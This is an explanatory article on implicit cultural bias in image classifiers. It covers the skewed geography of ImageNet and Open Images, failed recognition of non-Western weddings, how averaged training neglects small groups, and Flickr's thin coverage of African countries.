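# Implicit Cultural Bias in Machine Learning and the Under-representation of Non-Western Life in Image Data

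## What does implicit bias mean in machine learning?

In machine learning, programs derive their behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Implicit bias in this setting is an assumption that people make without noticing and that passes into data, labels, design choices or a trained model. In a glossary of fairness terms for developers, Google gives the example of an engineer who builds a program to recognise wedding photos and treats a white dress as the sign of a wedding. White dresses have been customary at weddings only in some cultures and periods.

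An engineer can build a biased program without holding any opinion about other people's weddings. If the program identifies brides by their white dresses, it will give a low score to a photo of a Hindu bride in a red sari and may give a high one to a photo of a girl in white at her first communion. Most research on such failures compares Western countries (usually North America, Western Europe and Australia) with the rest of the world. It deals with two separate problems: some ways of life hardly appear in the training data, and some groups appear often but are stereotyped.

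### Learning from examples

A classifier is a model that assigns one or more labels to an input, with a score for each. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson explains how one works with the example of skis and snowboards. A programmer measures the length and width of some of each and labels them correctly. These labelled examples are the training data, and each is a point on a chart of length against width. When given an unlabelled object, the program finds the five points nearest to it. If four are snowboards and one is a ski, the program labels the object "snowboard".

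Johnson then replaces the objects with people, the measurements with age, and the labels with "good with computers" and "bad with computers". If most of the older people in the data are labeled "bad with computers", the program gives a new older person the same label. The code contains no rule about the elderly. It only computes distances, and the stereotype lies in how the labeled points are distributed by age.

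Modern image classifiers work on a much larger scale, and their designers rarely pick features such as "white dress" by hand. A neural network, a model with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, starts from the colour values of the pixels. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the labels, and any visual pattern that helps predict a label can become a feature. If nearly all the pictures labelled "wedding" contain a white dress, the network learns the engineer's assumption from the pictures, without anyone building it in.

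Along the way the network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or picture so that similar things lie close together. It resembles the ski chart, but with hundreds of axes instead of two. A vision-language model, trained on pictures paired with text, places both in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced a well-known one, OpenAI's CLIP. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, CLIP learned to predict which text belonged with which picture, with 32,768 candidate texts at each step. Nobody had to label the pictures specially, because text that people had already put beside them on the web served as labels. That text also carried whatever those people took for granted.

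A vision-language model can also sort pictures under labels that nobody prepared it for. The user writes the candidate labels as short texts, the model computes an embedding for each, and the output is the label that best matches the picture. This is zero-shot classification. In *CLIP-Lite* (2021), which presents a variant of CLIP, the measure of a match is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. A formula called softmax then converts the similarities $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into probabilities:

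$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so a user who offers only "costume party", "theatre" and "parade" as labels for a wedding photo will get one of them as the best match, even if all three fit poorly.

### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is biased, whereas one whose readings scatter around the true weight is only imprecise. In everyday speech, bias usually means unfair treatment of a person or group. An unnoticed human assumption differs from both because it exists before any model does and may or may not lead to error or unfairness.

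*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) defines bias as the violation of a relevant standard of symmetry, an idea taken from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Error bias is a mismatch between a model and the thing it represents. Inequality bias is a difference in how a system treats groups. A system can have either kind without the other. For example, a classifier that misses one wedding in ten in every country makes errors but treats the countries alike. Unequal treatment is not always a fault. Waters and Honenberger mention a financial questionnaire that asks US citizens about their green card status, which ignores a relevant difference between citizens and noncitizens. By the same reasoning, a good wedding classifier should respond to different clothes in different places.

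Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" should imply blame. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) contrasts two accounts. On Kelly's account, bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, and so always a defect. On a neutral account, bias is whatever leads a mind or a machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits many. Human vision, for instance, relies on an assumption that light comes from above, which is why shaded circles on a flat page look like bumps and hollows. The assumption works well in sunlight but would fail for deep-sea creatures whose light came from below.

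The white-dress assumption has the same structure. It is fairly reliable where people learned it, and they have little reason to notice it until they look elsewhere. The main argument for the neutral account is that nobody can generalise from examples without some assumption of this kind, so no model can be free of all bias. In her March 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, Abeba Birhane reports that critics on the opposite side find the term "bias" already too mild, since it turns racism or misogyny into an abstraction and makes the resulting harm look accidental. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because explaining how an assumption arose does not settle who should have checked it.

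### The term in psychology

The word "implicit" came to this field from psychology. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) argued that even when people cannot recall or report a past experience, traces of it affect how they judge others. In one set of experiments, participants read a list of famous and unknown names, then later judged which names on a longer list were famous. They mistook some unknown names for famous ones because the names felt familiar from the first list, and they did so more readily when the name was a man's. Male and female participants both showed this bias. Greenwald and Banaji cautioned that most of their evidence came from North America in the late twentieth century, so the particular stereotypes were probably specific to that place and time.

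The meaning of "implicit" has since loosened. The review *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2019) found more support for using the word to mean only "indirectly measured", as with reaction times in the Implicit Association Test. In this sense, a bias can be implicit whether or not the person is aware of it.

An image classifier can have a bias that nobody has stated as a rule. This bias is not unconscious in the 1995 sense, which contrasts the reasons a person can report with the influences that escape the person's notice, because a classifier reports no reasons. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson imagines a woman whom three graduate programmes in mathematics reject. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. The second professes equality but finds her somehow unsuitable. The third is a program trained on the records of past students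 with successful careers, most of them men. An argument about women's abilities could at best change the minds of the two people, while the program's output would change only with its records or its design.

Describing a model as prejudiced can therefore mislead. Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making*, use "anthropomorphic bias" to mean the habit of attributing human cognitive biases, emotions or intentions to AI systems. They object that this habit obscures how engineers, data and algorithms interact to produce a result. The OECS entry contains a similar warning against uncritically applying tests of human bias to algorithms.

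### Three routes into a model

One source of implicit bias is a coverage gap, a shortage of training examples from some places or ways of life. Google calls this coverage bias, meaning that the population in the data differs from the population about which the model makes predictions. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that tags dishes from the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, by their specific names but tags dishes from the Global South simply as "food". A developer can easily overlook such a gap because the overall results may still look good. If 95 of every 100 wedding photos in a test show a white dress, a classifier that recognises all of those and none of the others still finds 95 per cent of the weddings.

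A learned association is a link between a group and a trait or role that a model picks up because it is frequent in the training data. Katzman and colleagues cite image taggers that apply "nurse" to pictures of female doctors. The training data for such taggers includes women but shows them too often in one role.

A link that a model learns from its data may or may not match the world. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson imagines a programmer who collects data at a library on the day when teenagers are teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. That sample would exaggerate the connection between age and trouble with computers. A random sample could still contain the connection if older people in general have more trouble, and the cause might be unequal opportunity rather than any natural difference. Written records can also misrepresent how often things happen. Google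 points out that "laughed" is more common in books than "breathed", so a model that estimated frequencies from books would probably rank laughing as more common than breathing.

Designers also build in assumptions directly when they choose features, such as the white dress, or labels. Katzman and colleagues give the example of an image tagger whose list of labels includes Christian objects but not the menorah, the Jewish candelabrum. Such a system cannot name a menorah until someone adds the label, no matter how many photos of menorahs it is trained on. Attempts to correct bias can also build in assumptions. Gilbert and Mintz examine two projects that tried to reduce gender stereotypes, one in image captions and one in word embeddings. Both relied on a fixed division between male and female, so their corrections assumed a particular view of gender.

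A single mistake may have several possible explanations. If a tagger labels a bride in a red sari "costume", its training data may contain too few such brides, the captions in that data may often pair saris with fancy dress, or its list of labels may have no better word. The remedy depends on the cause. Adding pictures of these brides can correct a shortage, but it would only repeat the association with fancy dress if the new pictures had the same captions.

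*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to narrow down why a caption omits an object. It compares four descriptions of the same picture: labels from people, labels from the computer vision component, captions from people and captions from the finished system. If an object appears in the human captions but not in the system's caption, the system lost it. If the vision component labelled the object, that component did not cause the omission. The comparison depends on the quality of the description treated as the truth, and people also leave things out of captions.

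### Two kinds of harm

Bias can cause practical harm. Katzman and colleagues define allocational harm as occurring when members of a group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, typically in employment, finance or housing. They consider image systems less prone to it because institutions seldom use such systems to allocate jobs or loans. Poor service is a milder practical harm. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of models that generate images from text, describes systems that work well for one group but badly for others, who must then put in extra effort. A family in Lagos whose phone cannot find their wedding photos would face this kind of harm.

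Representational harm concerns how a system portrays a group, or whether it portrays the group at all. An image tagger demeans a tradition when it labels a religious group's wedding clothing "costume", and it erases people in hijabs when it omits the tag "person" from their pictures. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) extends these categories from image tagging to algorithms in general and includes both over-exposure and under-exposure of a group. Katzman and colleagues hold that these harms damage the standing of the whole group, so they affect even members who never use the system.

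The relation between the two kinds of harm is less settled. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes unequal allocation of resources and services as a direct consequence of representational bias. That seems too strong, since a model may serve a region badly only because its training data included few pictures from there, with no stereotype involved. Still, the same test result can be evidence of both harms. If a system recognises household objects less accurately in photos from the Global South, people there get a worse product, and Katzman and colleagues would also count the difference as erasure.

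Preventing one harm can cause another. If developers delete every tag for religious dress, the system can't misapply those tags in a demeaning way, but it also can't recognise the dress. Katzman and colleagues think the choice depends partly on how the system is used. The makers of a social media platform might reasonably remove sensitive tags, while the makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind users might keep them and accept some mistakes.

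## Why did image classifiers recognise Western weddings and miss others?

The wedding example comes from tests that Google researchers ran on image classifiers in 2017 and 2018. Vision models have improved greatly since then, although *CultureVLM* (2025) still found vision-language models significantly weaker on Asian and African cultures than on North American ones. Later writers have sometimes attributed findings to the early tests that the tests do not contain. The popular explanation, that the models recognised weddings by the white dress, also has less direct support than one might expect.

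### Where the training pictures came from

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) examined two public collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and Open Images. Many developers trained their models on one of these because building a large collection from scratch is expensive. The paper, presented at a workshop on machine learning for the developing world, studied what would happen if developers did the same when building models for users in poorer countries.

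The first version of ImageNet appeared in 2009. Its 2012 release contains about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and each picture has a single, human-checked label. Open Images, from 2016, lists the web addresses of about 9 million pictures licensed for reuse. Its human-checked labels cover 6,012 categories, and one picture can have several labels.

The team had to infer where the pictures came from using indirect signs, such as accompanying text and information attached to a picture's web address. They could identify a country for roughly 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and for a smaller proportion of the 14 million pictures in a larger ImageNet release from autumn 2011.

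| Share of the located pictures | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | about 45% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Open Images | more than 32% | 1% | 2% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60 per cent of the pictures with a known location in Open Images, a greater skew than Shankar and colleagues had expected. In ImageNet, the United States had over a hundred times as many such pictures per inhabitant as China and India. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, while China and India together have more than a third.

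These shares cover only the pictures whose location Shankar and colleagues could identify, which they acknowledge may not be a uniform sample. They thought such errors were unlikely to change the overall trend, and a rough check supports them. India has nearly a fifth of the world's population. For its true share of Open Images to match, the team would have had to identify the location of pictures from elsewhere at more than ten times the rate for Indian ones.

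Another weakness of the ImageNet figures is that they describe the 14 million pictures in the 2011 release, whereas the ImageNet classifier in the study was trained on the 1.2 million in the 2012 set, which may have had a somewhat different mix of countries. Each country's share also includes pictures of every subject, so India's 2 per cent cannot be used to work out how many wedding pictures came from there. Nor does the country where a picture was taken determine the kind of wedding it shows, since some Indian brides marry in white and some couples hold Hindu weddings in New Jersey.

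### The bridegroom test

Shankar and colleagues then tested two publicly available classifiers, one trained on each collection. Both used Inception V3, a neural network design that did well on standard tests at the time. The wedding pictures in the study showed bridegrooms because ImageNet's categories left little choice. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) points out that the 1,000 categories include only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

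The team gathered test pictures in two ways. One was to ask paid raters in Hyderabad, in southern India, to find web pictures that matched given labels and came from a community the raters identified with. Spot checks suggested that their pictures of bridegrooms did represent Indian traditions. Labels such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America" were harder to match, because few people in Hyderabad belong to a community that has its own version of either.

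To cover more countries, the team searched a large store of web images. It chose 15 countries and combined guesses about each picture's location with labels from another classifier, similar to one that Google sells to businesses. This produced sets of pictures of bridegrooms, butchers, greengrocers and police officers from different countries.

The team scored each picture by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. If a model gives "bridegroom" a probability of 0.9, the natural logarithm is about −0.1, and if it gives 0.01, the logarithm is about −4.6. Scores closer to zero are better, and the measure distinguishes a narrow miss from a case where the model gave the correct label almost no probability.

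Both classifiers gave the Hyderabad bridegrooms far lower scores than the bridegrooms in the standard test sets. The Open Images classifier also gave the raters' pictures lower scores for the label "woman", so the problem was not confined to weddings. Among the web images, most bridegrooms from the United States got high scores, while the scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread much more evenly from low to high. Pictures from Australia got consistent scores, as the American ones did. Shankar and colleagues confirmed the trend in several other countries.

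Some categories showed no such difference. The team took this as a sign that the training data covered those categories better. It could also mean that the things in these categories look much the same everywhere, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The most serious caveat, which Shankar and colleagues state themselves, is that image classifiers helped select the test pictures. The raters used web search, which relies partly on classifiers, and the team used a classifier to filter the web images. A picture of a bridegroom that no classifier could recognise was therefore unlikely to enter the test. The pictures included were probably easier to recognise than average, so the real gap may have been larger. But the filter could also have exaggerated the gap if it let in pictures of wedding guests labelled "bridegroom", because the tested model would have been right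 to give them low scores for that label.

A shortage of training pictures is the most plausible explanation for the low scores, but the study did not establish the cause. Nobody added Indian weddings to the training data, retrained the model and measured the change. The same pattern appeared in two models with different training data, so a quirk of one collection is unlikely to explain it, but both collections were skewed towards the same countries. Photos from different countries may also differ in their cameras, lighting or framing, which could have affected the scores.

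### Chain mail and faces

The ImageNet classifier often labelled the Hyderabad bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. It labelled others "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment", a priest's robe. The category list helps explain these answers, because one of its labels always has to score highest. Besides bridegroom, its only categories for people are scuba diver and baseball player, so if a man in heavily embroidered clothes does not score well as a bridegroom, the best remaining match is likely to be a garment. "Chain mail" is therefore poor evidence that the model had learned a link between Indians and armour.

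To find out which parts of a picture had led to these answers, Shankar and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the model's output. Their method resembled SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of a picture and averages the resulting maps so that stray spots cancel out. Most of the wrong labels named something to wear, but in every case they looked at, the map highlighted the person's face and not the clothes, which the team called surprising.

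The finding counts against the idea that the models failed because they had learned one kind of wedding outfit. The alternative explanation is unclear, because a saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output but not which features of those parts matter. The relevant feature might have been skin colour, a beard or the edge of a turban. Some South Asian bridegrooms wear a sehra, a veil of beads or flowers that hangs over the face, and the beads might well resemble chain mail, though this is a guess. If the model did depend on faces, adding pictures of unfamiliar wedding clothes might help less than adding pictures of the people who wear them.

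### The bride labelled "performance art"

In July 2018, James Zou and Londa Schiebinger of Stanford University gave a more striking version of this example in a comment in Nature. They wrote that vision algorithms label a traditional American bride in white "bride", "dress", "woman" and "wedding", but label a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". They attributed this partly to ImageNet's lack of geographical diversity, and cited Shankar and colleagues for the labels. But the text of that study reports neither "performance art" nor "costume", and the wedding pictures it discusses are of bridegrooms.

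The wedding example most likely comes from a pair of pictures that Google researchers used in talks. VentureBeat's *Google's Inclusive Images Competition spurs development of less biased image classification AI* (2018) describes a December 2018 presentation by Pallavi Baljekar of Google Brain, Google's AI research group. Baljekar showed two photos of brides that an Inception V3 model had labelled. For a white bride in a long Western dress, the labels included "dress", "women", "wedding" and "bride". For a bride of Asian descent in traditional dress, they included "clothing", "event" and "performance art", and the model did not detect a person in the picture. MIT Technology Review's *AI has a culturally biased worldview*, which covers the same talk, describes the second bride as an Indian woman in a sari.

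The labels for the bride in white almost exactly match those in the Nature comment, and "performance art" is unlikely to appear twice by chance. But Baljekar gave the talk nearly five months after the comment appeared, and VentureBeat does not list "costume". Zou and Schiebinger may have seen the pictures at an earlier event or heard about them from the researchers. No earlier publication of the labels is known, so the connection is probable but unproven.

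The labels also suggest that the model learned from Open Images, which has a longer list of labels than ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories. A classifier limited to those 1,000 could not have labelled anyone "bride", because its only categories for people are diver, bridegroom and baseball player. It could not have used "woman" either, since Shankar and colleagues note that ImageNet has no category matching that Open Images label. If the model did learn from Open Images, the figure of 45 per cent American pictures, which Zou and Schiebinger give just before the example, describes the wrong dataset. Their argument still holds, because Open Images was also heavily American and European.

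In September 2018, Google published *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition* (Doshi, 2018), which announced a contest for models that cope better with skewed training data. The announcement included four wedding photos donated by Google employees, each with the labels from a standard classifier trained on Open Images beneath it. Doshi, a product manager at Google, wrote that the classifier did not properly apply wedding labels to traditions from different parts of the world. In a later talk, transcribed on VoiceTube, Doshi's colleague Jacqueline Pan explained that the label "wedding" appeared on the pictures to the left but not on the one to the right.

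The four photos chosen to illustrate the problem and the two brides show that the failure happened, but not how common it is. They also help show what kind of failure it was. "Clothing" and "event" are correct but vague labels for a bride in a sari, and a model could produce them simply because its training data contained few such brides. "Performance art" is false, and may reflect a learned association between elaborate clothes and people on a stage.

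### How a rule can be accurate and still miss a group

A single label can cover pictures that have little in common. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) notes that an Indian wedding looks very different from an American one, although English has one word for both. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can affect a model.

Suppose a collection of 10,000 photos has 950 of Western weddings, 50 of other weddings and 9,000 with no wedding. A white dress is visible in 90 per cent of the Western weddings, 4 per cent of the other weddings and 1 per cent of the non-weddings. The model labels a photo "wedding" if it shows a white dress and "not a wedding" otherwise.

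| Group | Photos | White dress visible | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western weddings | 950 | 90% | 855 | 95 |
| Other weddings | 50 | 4% | 2 | 48 |
| Non-weddings | 9,000 | 1% | 8,910 | 90 |

The rule gives 233 wrong answers and is 97.7 per cent accurate, but it finds 855 of the 950 Western weddings and only 2 of the 50 others. A developer who suspected that the many non-weddings were inflating the accuracy might check the weddings separately. The rule finds 857 of all 1,000 weddings, so this check would still not reveal that it misses nearly all the weddings of one group.

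The average error is the sum of each group's share of the photos multiplied by the error within that group. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $e_g$ is its error, then

$$E = \sum_g p_g \, e_g$$

For the white-dress rule this gives

$$E = (0.095 \times 0.10) + (0.005 \times 0.96) + (0.90 \times 0.01) = 0.0233$$

The rule is wrong about 96 per cent of the other weddings, but these make up only 0.5 per cent of the images, so they add less than half a percentage point to the average error. Finding all 48 of the missed weddings, with no new mistakes, would raise the accuracy only from 97.7 to about 98.2 per cent. The developer could get the same gain by finding 5 per cent more of the Western weddings.

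Most training minimises the average error over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) notes that the error on rare categories "has no reason to be small", because they contribute so little to the total. The same reasoning applies to a rare group within a category. *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (2024) calls the result group imbalance, and adds that the training data usually does not record which examples belong to which group. The label "wedding", for example, does not distinguish Western weddings from others.

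Using a helpful feature can even raise the average error. Suppose that the model can also detect flower garlands, and that a garland is visible in 80 per cent of the other weddings, none of the Western ones and 1 per cent of the non-weddings. For simplicity, assume that no photo contains both a garland and a white dress. A rule that answers "wedding" for either feature finds 42 of the 50 other weddings instead of 2, but it also mistakes another 90 non-weddings for weddings. It removes 40 errors and adds 90, so the total rises from 233 to 283.

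A classifier trained to minimise the number of errors will therefore not use the garland to identify weddings, even though garlands are as common in non-weddings as white dresses. Using the dress also causes 90 false alarms, but it correctly identifies 855 Western weddings. Using the garland would reduce the number of errors only if it caused fewer than 40 false alarms, so garlands would have to appear in less than about 0.44 per cent of the non-weddings. In a collection like this one, a feature of a rare kind of wedding has to be far more distinctive than a feature of a common one before using it reduces errors.

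Unlike this sum, which counts mistakes, real training usually averages the negative log-likelihood. A photo whose correct label is given a probability of 0.01 counts about 44 times as much as one whose correct label is given 0.9. A badly misclassified wedding therefore has more influence than its share of the photos suggests, and small groups are neglected less than in the example. But each group's average loss is still multiplied by its share of the photos. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and a batch of 256 photos from this collection would contain about 24 Western weddings and, on average, just over one of the others. A large network might also memorise the 50 other weddings without learning anything that helped it recognise a new one.

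Something similar happened with Google's drawing game Quick, Draw!, in which people around the world sketched objects and a model tried to guess what they were. In the talk on VoiceTube, Doshi recalled that most players who drew a shoe drew a similar one, so the model learned to recognise that kind of shoe but not other styles. Inviting players from everywhere had not been enough, because most of their drawings were still alike.

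### What balancing the data can do

Including equal numbers of Western and other weddings achieves very little if the model can detect only white dresses. Suppose the collection now has 500 Western weddings, 500 others and the same 9,000 non-weddings. The model finds 450 of the Western weddings (90 per cent) and 20 of the others (4 per cent), the same rates as before. The average error rises from 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, which only makes the failure easier to notice.

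Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers does not help either. A model that can detect only white dresses has to give the same score to every photo without one. In the original collection, 143 of the 9,053 photos without a white dress show weddings, so the best score for all of them is 1.6 per cent. After balancing, 530 of 9,440 such photos show weddings, and the best score rises to 5.6 per cent. A photo of a bride in a red sari gets this higher score, but so does a photo of a car park.

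The garland changes the outcome:

| Features the rule uses | Western and other weddings in the data | Western weddings found | Other weddings found | False alarms | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dress | 950 and 50 | 855 | 2 | 90 | 2.33% |
| White dress or garland | 950 and 50 | 855 | 42 | 180 | 2.83% |
| White dress | 500 and 500 | 450 | 20 | 90 | 6.20% |
| White dress or garland | 500 and 500 | 450 | 420 | 180 | 3.10% |

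A rule that uses the garland identifies 84 per cent of the other weddings, whatever the mix of images. The mix determines whether training would produce that rule, because using the garland raises the average error in the original collection but halves it in the balanced one. Balancing the data therefore works by making a second feature worth using, and it can do so only if the model can detect such a feature.

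The balanced collection in this example required 450 new photos of other weddings. A developer who cannot get them might instead give each of the 50 existing photos ten times the weight and reduce the weight of the Western ones. Each rule would then have the same average error as in the balanced collection. But there would still be only 50 photos of other weddings, and if 20 of them came from one family's album, the model might learn to recognise that family's garden. *Representation Matters* (2021) states more generally that when weights compensate for a skewed sample, some other combination of sample and weights gives the same result on average with less random variation.

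The opposite approach is to discard 900 good photos, leaving 50 Western weddings and 50 others. Learning theory usually predicts more error with less data. Even so, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, report that practitioners often get their best results for the worst-served group by discarding data. Their explanation concerns linear classifiers, which separate categories with a straight boundary, and data in which extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group will contain more of these extremes, which can push the boundary to one side. Cutting the groups to the same size makes the boundary symmetrical again. So the proportions can matter for a reason that the garland example leaves out, at least when the model already has features that distinguish the groups.

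Training could also minimise the error of the worst-served group instead of the average, which *Representation Matters* calls group distributionally robust optimisation. Under the white-dress rule, the worst-served group is the other weddings, with an error of 96 per cent. With the garland added, their error falls to 16 per cent, which is still the highest of the three groups. Training this way would therefore favour the rule with the garland even in the original collection. However, someone would have to record which group each wedding belongs to, and country of origin would be an incomplete guide even if it were known. For Open Images, Shankar and colleagues could not determine it for about 7 million of the 9 million pictures.

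### A second feature in practice

An experiment with CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, resembles the garland example. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, collected photos of weddings from various cultures and found that CLIP mainly recognised white weddings. CLIP compared each photo with the single word "wedding", as is usual in zero-shot classification.

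Menon and Vondrick replaced the single word with a list of visible features. They asked GPT-3, a language model also made by OpenAI, what to look for in a photo of each category, and had CLIP judge how well each feature matched the picture. If a category's list has $n$ features, and $f_i$ measures how well feature $i$ fits the picture, the category's score is the average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}{n}$$

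The classifier picks the category with the highest score. Because the score is an average, a wedding can still score well if one or two of the listed features are missing.

At first this did not remove the bias. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, but it showed much the same bias as CLIP and mostly described a wedding as having a groom in a tuxedo. Menon and Vondrick then edited the list by hand, adding versions in which the groom wore a dashiki, a garment common in West Africa, or a kimono. They counted a photo as a wedding if any version scored higher than the competing categories. This method recognised the varied weddings significantly more accurately than CLIP had with the single word.

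Nobody retrained CLIP for this, so it must already have been able to match pictures of dashikis and kimonos to their names, or the new descriptions would have made no difference. But it did not connect those clothes strongly enough with the word "wedding". A lack of training pictures may have caused that weakness, but a few words made up for much of it here. The result also gives the clothing explanation some of the support that the 2017 saliency maps did not provide, although it concerns a different model.

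Menon and Vondrick describe the correction as partial. Whoever edits the list has to know what people wear, so the correction doesn't help with traditions the editor has never heard of. Each new garment can also cause false positives, as the garland did, because people wear kimonos to festivals and tea ceremonies as well as weddings.

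## Where do training images come from, and which places are missing?

Recent vision-language models learn from far more pictures than the classifiers of 2017 did, sometimes billions, and most of the pictures come from the web. A photo of a wedding in rural Sierra Leone can enter the training data only if someone posts it on a public website, with text that a collector's program can find and use. These conditions are much easier to meet in some countries than in others.

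### Who puts pictures on the web

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet and about 2 billion remain offline. According to a news report on the same figures (Wang, 2026), 93 per cent of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Mobile phone ownership is over 95 per cent in high-income countries and 57 per cent in low-income ones. A year earlier, ITU (2025) put internet use at 36 per cent in Africa, 77 per cent in Asia-Pacific and around 90 per cent in Europe and the Americas.

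People who are offline can appear in image collections only if someone else uploads pictures of them. People who are online may be missing too, because some share their photos only in private, such as by sending wedding pictures to relatives in a chat. Even for public photos, the builders of image collections have often searched only a few sites. Every picture in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and ImageNet drew partly on Flickr too.

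In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) examined what someone collecting images from Flickr would find for 54 African countries. They searched for each country's name, alone and with the word "people", and gathered photos from 2004 to 2022. They focused mainly on geotagged photos, which have coordinates attached by a camera or user. The search for "Sierra Leone" returned 7,303 geotagged photos. The search for "Switzerland", a country with a similar population, returned 129,518, about 18 times as many.

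If everyone online uploaded photos at the same rate, today's difference in internet access would produce roughly a threefold gap. Access was more unequal when people uploaded these photos, but tourism and Flickr's popularity probably mattered too. Official language made no measurable difference to the number of photos from African countries.

Some places within countries are also underrepresented. In most of the countries studied, the most photos came from areas of middling wealth and the fewest from the poorest areas. Madagascar was an exception, but its photos from poor areas came from along the main roads near national parks.

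### Pictures by visitors

Visitors took many of the African photos. Naggita and colleagues collected 2,000 geotagged photos from each of eight countries and compared each photo's location with the photographer's home as listed on Flickr. For every 100 photos by residents, visitors took 269 in Sierra Leone, 372 in the Central African Republic and 435 in Djibouti, compared with 69 in Switzerland and 51 in both Finland and Cyprus.

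The contrast is less sharp than these samples suggest. Most of the sampled Swiss photos dated from 2004 to 2006, while the African ones covered a longer period. Across all the photos the team gathered, visitors outnumbered residents in Switzerland as well, by 139 to 100, though in Sierra Leone the ratio rose to 429 to 100. An emigrant who photographs a family wedding on a trip home also counts as a visitor. People seldom label a picture of their own street with the name of their country, so a search by country name may favour visitors' photos everywhere.

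Paid workers sorted the 16,000 sampled photos by content and found almost no difference in setting between Africa and Europe. About 78 per cent of the African photos and 79 per cent of the European ones showed outdoor scenes, and only about 10 per cent from either continent showed a home. Naggita and colleagues suggest that people of similar backgrounds may be taking the pictures in both places.

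Even if 10 per cent of each country's geotagged photos showed homes, Switzerland would have about 13,000 such pictures and Sierra Leone about 700. About 80 per cent of the photos in the African searches carried Flickr's default licence, "All Rights Reserved". If that rate holds for Sierra Leone, a developer who respected the licences could use only about 140 of its pictures of homes, too few for a model to learn much about the country's kitchens, bedrooms and family celebrations.

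### Search words, captions and labels

A collector who uses a search engine has to choose a language. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2021) point out in *Dataset Diversity* that ImageNet's builders translated their English search terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Search engines index pictures by the words on the surrounding page, so these searches were unlikely to find pages in Hindi or Swahili. Mandal and colleagues count Spanish as a European language and so as a source of Western bias, which is a little harsh, since a Spanish search can also find pages from Latin America.

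To measure the effect, they searched for five occupations, such as "nurse" and "CEO", in the main languages of nine regions, using software that made each search appear to come from the matching region. They cropped 900 faces from the results and measured the difference between two faces as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The average difference was 0.980 within a region's results and 0.989 across regions.

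This result is weak evidence that searching in more languages produces more variety. The gap is tiny, and a set of faces from Flickr scored higher (0.994) than the mixed set that Mandal and colleagues had built for diversity (0.990). The network that produced the embeddings was trained on ImageNet, so it may be poor at detecting differences that matter outside the West. The test also changed language and location together and kept little of each picture except the face.

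Training data for vision-language models excludes photos without captions, and a collection limited to English excludes photos captioned in other languages. Dataset builders often also discard image-caption pairs that an existing model scores as poor matches. If that model does not recognise a Hindu wedding, it may reject a photo correctly captioned as a wedding.

Labels can similarly exclude pictures. A collector who searches for "wedding dress" will miss a photo captioned "lehenga", the long embroidered skirt that many Indian brides wear. Researchers often struggle to find out whose vocabulary or judgement shaped a collection. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked the documentation of 16 resources, five of which pair images with text. All 16 named the sources of their content, but only nine mentioned the people who labelled or checked it, and none recorded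 those people's backgrounds in a form that others could inspect.

### Finding countries in captions

Few pictures in the largest web collections carry coordinates, so *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) relies on place names in the captions. It covers three English-language collections that developers commonly use for training: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M). Re-LAION and DataComp come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and CC12M comes from Google's own crawlers.

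The team chose 20 things found almost everywhere:

- **Buildings and rooms:** house, apartment, bedroom, kitchen, toilet, living room, office, hotel, shop
- **Landscapes:** mountain, hill, lake, beach, island, valley
- **Other things:** car, road, jewellery, wedding dress, flag

For each word, it took up to a million captions from each collection. It avoided broad categories such as food and festivals because they take different forms in different cultures. That makes countries easier to compare, but the count excludes things that exist in only a few places.

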